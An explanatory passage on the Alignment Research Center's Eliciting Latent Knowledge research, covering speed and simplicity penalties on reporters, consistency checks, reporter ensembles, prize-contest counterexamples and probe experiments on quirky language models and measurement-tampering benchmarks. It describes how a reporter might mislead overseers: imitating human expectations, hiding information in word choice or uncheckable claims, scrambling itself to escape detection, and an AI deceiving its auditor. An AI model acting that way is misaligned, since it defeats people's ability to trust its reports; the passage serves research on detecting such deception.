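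Another reader of *Prizes for ELK proposals* questioned ARC's claim that the simulator always shows the stronger negative correlation in such cases. The simulator's answers depend on human expectations and on how often the diamond looks safe, while the translator's depend on the predictor's beliefs. If the predictor assigned a 25 percent chance each to tampering and a successful defense, and no chance to both happening together, honest answers would show a slightly stronger negative correlation than the simulator's, and the check would penalize them.

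Consistency checks might also make lying require more computation. A reporter that doesn't know which other inputs the checker will use has to prepare for an enormous number of combinations. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about two witnesses who can't communicate. One witness can work out the most convincing story, but two witnesses have to agree on a story without each knowing what the other was asked, which in general they can't do even with exponential time.

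ARC suspects that some way to cheat always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. A bad reporter could get past the correlation check by starting from the simulator's answers, finding correlations that would seem suspicious, and adjusting the answers to remove them without changing the predicted video. Choosing the direction of each adjustment requires information about where people's expectations are wrong. Getting that information from the predictor means running the predictor on several inputs, which could take longer than honest translation.

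A small intermediate model would avoid this computation. In ARC's example, the human model has N nodes, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10^12 × N. Running the intermediate model a million times would then involve 2 × 10^6 × N nodes, or two millionths of the predictor. That is much less computation than the translator needs if it has to read a sizable fraction of the predictor.

ARC doesn't argue that such a model is likely to exist. The model would have to be only twice the size of people's own model, yet capture facts they have failed to learn even with AI help, such as the effect of the memory accesses. This is more plausible for one fact than for every fact a varied set of checks might involve. ARC calls its argument "very far from watertight" and thinks some consistency check may well give the translator a large advantage in computation.

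ARC was most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. The translator's answers are consistent because they expose structure in the predictor, while the simulator's are consistent because it searches for a consistent explanation of the video. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* continued this work in December 2022 by looking for the reasons behind correlations in a model's output.

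### Lookup tables and colliding spheres

Evan Hubinger is more skeptical than ARC. Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) answers arguments on both sides. Its main objection to ARC's proposal is that a strong enough preference for speed selects a lookup table, which stores the answer to every training question and computes almost nothing. Because the table is useless for new questions, the penalty has to include description length to rule it out, but then the translator may lose because its description is too long. Hubinger had found many additional terms that help the translator more than the simulator, but none that worked without a simplicity term.

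With the penalty ℓ + log₂ t, for example, each extra bit of description has to be offset by halving the running time. A translator 100 bits longer than the simulator would have to be 2^100 (more than 10^30) times faster to match the simulator's penalty. A penalty proportional to running time, like the one in ARC's sample code, can give speed more weight, but someone has to choose that weight without knowing which value would select the translator.

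*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) replies that a moderate preference for speed need not hurt performance much. It proposes starting with a low limit on computation and raising it until the model does its task well. The post is about models that pretend to share their developers' goals, and it argues that these are probably slower than honest models because they have to work out in every episode that they should pretend. That reasoning does not carry over to reporters, because if the simulator is faster than the translator, gradually raising the limit reaches the simulator first.

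Hubinger also argues that fast programs often generalize badly. Suppose a model learns to predict spheres bouncing in a box, and during training most of them collide only with their neighbors. The simplest program has one rule for collisions between any two spheres. A faster program checks only for collisions between neighbors, and it fails once the spheres mix. Hubinger replies that a training set with enough mixing would teach the general rule, and that even the local program would handle collisions at new positions within a region. This is only partly reassuring for reporters, because the cases missing from their training set are the hidden thefts that people can't label.

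### Gates, layers and steps

"Speed" can mean several things. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists three quantities a penalty could use: the network's size, its average number of computations on a task, and its depth as a circuit. Hubinger groups circuit size, circuit depth and program running time as speed priors, and commenters on *Musings on the Speed Prior* disputed whether they belong together.

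Circuit size counts logic gates, so it measures both description length and computation. The circuit distillation prior uses this measure. Hubinger considers it an advantage that the balance between speed and simplicity does not have to be tuned, but knows of no reason why the balance built into circuit size should be the one that selects the translator. One commenter objected to calling circuit size a speed prior.

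Circuit depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Another commenter pointed out that a lookup table with n entries needs a depth of about log n, whereas a circuit that reports whether a number is odd only needs to read its last bit, so a depth penalty would favor that circuit over the table. Hubinger answered that any realistic task would need more depth than the table.

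In experiments on *double descent*, networks just large enough to perfectly fit their training data generalize worse than both smaller and larger ones. Hubinger takes this as a warning against selecting the smallest network that fits, but adds that penalizing depth may avoid the problem, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. A commenter replies that these experiments vary the width, which barely changes running time, so they provide no evidence about speed.

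ARC's Game of Life comparison also depends on how computation is measured. Matching a pattern of 10,000 cells one at a time takes about 10,000 steps, and a circuit needs a similar number of gates. But a circuit can check all the cells at once and combine the results in pairs, which takes about 14 layers. A depth penalty on the translator would therefore grow with the logarithm of n, and the appendix's argument that the translator eventually loses to the simulator would require an estimate of the simulator's depth.

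## Trying the penalties on trained models

The counterexamples show how each penalty could fail, but those situations may not arise with a real model. In an appendix to ARC's report, Christiano and colleagues consider what to do if a powerful AI arrives with almost no time to prepare for it. They would train many reporters under different penalties and treat an action as suspect if any of the reporters indicates tampering.

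### One alarm is enough

A reporter that does well on the training questions but fails on harder ones is probably doing something like human simulation, so it misses what a person would miss. If one reporter describes tampering that no person would have suspected, ARC would believe it even if all the others give a different answer. Developers can then experiment with penalties more freely, because a penalty that selects a simulator doesn't prevent ARC from believing another reporter.

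This reasoning fails if training rewards any of the reporters for raising alarms or for differing from the rest. More reporters can also mean more false alarms. If 20 reporters each wrongly flagged 1 percent of safe plans, independently, together they would flag about 18 percent.

ARC would vary the network designs and training methods as well as the penalties. Besides the penalty on reading the predictor's late stages, it favors this mixture:

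penalty = c + g + μt

Here c is the reporter's complexity, t is its computation time, and g is how much simpler a predictor could be than the real one and still work with the reporter. ARC would adjust μ (mu), which sets the balance between speed and complexity, but insists that c and g have equal weight, probably because both are measured in bits. If g counted double, a reporter could store part of the predictor and check for it, and each stored bit would add one unit to the penalty through c and remove two through g.

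An invented example shows why it helps to try several values of μ. Suppose the direct translator has a c + g of 300 and a running time of 1, the human simulator has a c + g of 100 and a running time of 5, and a lookup table of training answers has a c + g of 10,000 and a running time of 0.1.

| μ | Direct translator | Human simulator | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 310 | 150 | 10,001 |
| 1,000 | 1,300 | 5,100 | 10,100 |
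| 100,000 | 100,300 | 500,100 | 20,000 |

The translator has the lowest penalty only when μ is between 50 and about 10,800. Nobody would know that range in advance, which was Hubinger's complaint about weighting speed, but an ensemble needs only one reporter trained with μ in that range. Developers could identify and discard the lookup tables by testing the reporters on easy questions left out of training. No value of μ helps, however, if the translator is both longer and slower than the simulator, as it may be in the Game of Life example.

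ARC would also vary the training data. Some reporters would learn from a small set of carefully checked labels, and others from questions chosen to be as hard as possible for a simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought all this could plausibly work in practice when the only difficulty is translating between two models of the world. They expected it to fail for large models that learn or plan internally.

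### Stand-ins for length and time

ARC uses the sum of the squared parameters as a proxy for description length, though a footnote in the report concedes that this is probably not the most realistic choice. Suppose one reporter has a single weight of 1, and another has a thousand different weights of about 0.01. Their sums of squares are 1 and about 0.1, so the penalty favors the second reporter even though it takes far more bits to write down. ARC also mentions early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every detail of the data, and expects its counterexample to defeat essentially all such proxies.

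Gradient descent cannot reduce a reporter's running time unless the reporter can stop early, so developers would have to train reporters of several sizes and compare them. Comparing sizes alone would not separate speed from simplicity, because an extra layer adds both parameters and running time. Developers could separate the two by running the same layer several times, which adds running time but no parameters.

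Calculating g is harder because it requires searching for an alternative predictor while the reporter is still training. ARC warns that the reporter could lower its penalty by making a simpler predictor hard for the search to find.

### Settling for a reporter that contains the translator

ARC would also settle for a best-scoring reporter that merely uses direct translation, which makes the condition on the penalty R easier to meet. If B is a reporter that combines the translator with shortcuts, and S is the human simulator, the condition is now

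R(B) < R(S)

Suppose the translator takes 100 units of time, the simulator 80, and the translator with shortcuts 60. A time penalty then selects the translator with shortcuts instead of the translator itself, which still achieves the weaker goal. Shortcuts don't help a pure complexity penalty, because they make a reporter longer. ARC therefore places its hopes here in the penalties for computation time and late stages, combined with consistency checks.

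To separate the translator from the shortcuts, ARC suggests *imitative generalization*, a training method that searches for information a person could use to do a task, instead of searching directly for a network that does it. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. A person with AI assistants tries to answer the training questions while keeping the penalty low. A model learns to predict how well they would do with any given piece of information.
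2. A search finds the information that gives the best score. If B is the best reporter, this should include instructions for translating and a set of shortcuts.
3. When people want honest answers, they follow the translation instructions and ignore the shortcuts.

In the robber case, for example, a person who read the instruction "answer 'safe' if nobody could notice a theft" would see that following it improves the score without determining whether the diamond is there.

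Imitative generalization has to find tricks at least as good as those gradient descent finds, in a form that people can use. Writing these tricks out for people may take more computation than building them into a network. ARC was unsure it could get the method to work at all, but considered it particularly promising in combination with the mixture of penalties above.

### What the prize contest added

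To win a prize in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2022 contest, a proposal had to survive every known counterexample, so that the breaker needed a new assumption to defeat it. ARC offered up to $50,000 for an idea it had not considered, if the idea was promising enough or took a new idea to break. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each.

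Because the human simulator's answers depend only on the video, some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center countered with a reporter that works out which stories a person would find consistent with the video, then picks one using the predictor's state as a *random seed*, an arbitrary number that determines a random choice.

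Suppose the video shows a diamond, and a person would consider tampering and a successful defense equally likely. The reporter might add up some of the predictor's values and report tampering if the total is even. Its answers would vary between worlds with identical videos, but they would have nothing to do with what happened. People are confident of the answers to the training questions, so every scenario the reporter could pick there matches the label. Computing the total adds very little length or running time, so wherever the simulator is much shorter and faster than the translator, this reporter is too. Penalties on complexity or time do not help in those cases. In ARC's ensemble, such a reporter would also raise an alarm for about half of the safe plans whose videos were this ambiguous.

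Other entrants rewarded answers useful to a second AI, for instance one that tries to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Randomly chosen stories may be of little use to a second AI with limited computation. But a reporter could use its choice of words as a code, or hide information in its answers about things nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. ARC gave prizes to proposals that prevented the simpler codes, because defeating those proposals required the extra assumption that a reporter can efficiently hide information in a plausible story.

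Entrants also tried to detect a simulator by checking whether it resembles a model of human behavior. A scrambled simulator escapes detection because it gives the same answers in a form that nobody can easily adapt to other tasks. Scrambling makes the simulator longer and slower, but not enough to matter if the translator is much longer and slower still.

One of the winning ideas is to train a series of reporters for increasingly capable predictors and penalize the complexity of the change from each reporter to the next, rather than each reporter's total complexity. For a simple predictor, the translator may be the shortest reporter. Suppose each later update to the translator takes 1,000 bits, while switching to a simulator would take a million. After 5,000 updates, the translator could be five times as long as the simulator, but the penalty would never have favored switching.

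ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, different way of predicting the world and gradually relies on it more. The translator then needs a new set of translations all at once. If these take more than a million bits, training adds a simulator for the new part and leaves the old translations in place. The reporter may then be honest only about facts that the predictor represents in the old way.

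Another proposal was to keep only reporters that agree with one another, which is the opposite of ARC's rule. Agreement helps only if some of the reporters are translators. If training favors a particular kind of simulator, the reporters that agree will be simulators.

### Which reporter ordinary training finds

Experiments on language models give some evidence about which reporter training produces without a special penalty. They use *probes*, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity and so act as very simple reporters. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions, which produced 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it named Bob. In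 arithmetic, for example, when the prompt names Bob, the model accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 24 + 13 = 47.

The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe could fit the training data by tracking either the right answer or the answer the model is about to give, and only Bob's questions separate the two. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, which served as the floor, and one trained and tested on Alice's scored 0.87, the ceiling. The best method scored 0.79, closing 75 percent of the gap between them. Excluding question sets where the floor and ceiling were almost equal, the share of the gap closed ranged from 40 percent on science questions to 92 percent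 on which hemisphere a city is in.

Every probe was a weighted sum of the activity in one layer. A very short and fast translator therefore existed for these questions, and ordinary training usually found something close to it. This is encouraging for current models, but it does not resolve ARC's counterexamples, which concern predictors whose translators are long or slow. Bob's mistakes also follow simple rules, whereas a human simulator has to reproduce everything a person would infer.

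Probes on the middle layers tended to track the truth, while those on later layers sometimes copied the model's false answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that achieved at least 95 percent of the best layer's advantage over guessing on the kind of question used in training. ARC had compared its late-stage penalty to attaching a reporter to every layer and preferring the earlier ones, so this result gives that penalty some support.

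The other finding concerns a method that requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to about one. Its probes rarely copied the false answers, but they closed only 54 percent of the gap, and 15 percent when trained on all the questions. This consistency check is much weaker than the ones ARC has in mind. A human simulator would pass it, because a person who believes the diamond is in the room also denies that it is missing.

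*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) recreates the SmartVault in a set of short, generated Python programs. In each program, a robber and a protector act on a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. A robber might take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, while other code makes the other two measurements look normal.

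A model was trained to predict the measurements on 5,000 trusted programs, where the measurements always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10 percent of the untrusted programs, all three measurements indicate that the diamond is present when it is gone. The task was to tell these cases from real successes without true labels for the untrusted programs. Four techniques beat the simple baselines, which included training only on the trusted programs. One of the four looked for activity inside the model associated with contradictory measurements, which are a likely sign of failed tampering. The paper is inconsistent about how close the techniques came to a probe trained on the true labels.

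In another of the four datasets, stories describe an AI that has to earn a profit and may deceive its auditor instead. Probes trained only on trusted stories, which are the easy cases, scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank faked successes above real ones. A probe trained on the true labels was almost perfect, so the model did contain the information needed to tell them apart. Together with the results on Alice and Bob, this suggests that the task and the place where the probe reads the model strongly affect which reporter training finds.

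Roger and colleagues expect training on trusted examples to work when the truth is easier to compute than the combined measurements, provided the untrusted cases are not too different from the trusted ones. This is close to ARC's condition for a speed penalty to favor the translator. But the benchmarks do not measure how much computation the truth or the combined measurements take, so they do not test that explanation.

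More recent work has also focused on the training examples. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a flaw in training a probe on a model's own right and wrong answers. The right answers come mostly from questions the model can answer reliably and the wrong ones from questions it can't, so a probe can score well by telling the two kinds of question apart. The paper proposes using only questions the model normally gets right. The model's usual answer serves as the true example, and repeated sampling with more randomness eventually produces a false one.

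None of these experiments compares penalties on complexity or computation time. Mallen and colleagues used a single penalty value for their basic logistic regression probe. To test the penalties directly, researchers could keep the same models and labels, vary the reporter's size, depth and penalty, and check which versions detect the fake successes. That would show which reporter a penalty selects in the models tested, but a later predictor could still reverse the result.

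### ARC's odds and its next step

In the 2021 report, Christiano gave about a 50 percent chance that ELK has a worst-case solution, and a 25 percent chance of progress within a year major enough to change the overall picture. In the discussion after the contest, an ARC researcher put the chance of a full solution at perhaps one in three. The researcher said that nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not revealed a fundamental obstacle.

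In November 2022 Christiano wrote about *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which looks for signs that a model produced its output in an unusual way, rather than asking the model what happened. In the SmartVault, such a detector would flag a plan if the diamond appeared on video for a different reason than usual. ARC's work on gliders a month later is part of the same line of research.

Mallen and colleagues tried a simple version on their models. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new example fell from that pattern. The best methods distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average score of 0.95, without using any of Bob's questions to build the detector. A detector like this needs no penalty because it doesn't require a choice between a translator and a simulator. Someone still has to decide how unusual an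 example must be before the detector flags it, which is difficult when the only trusted examples are easy ones.
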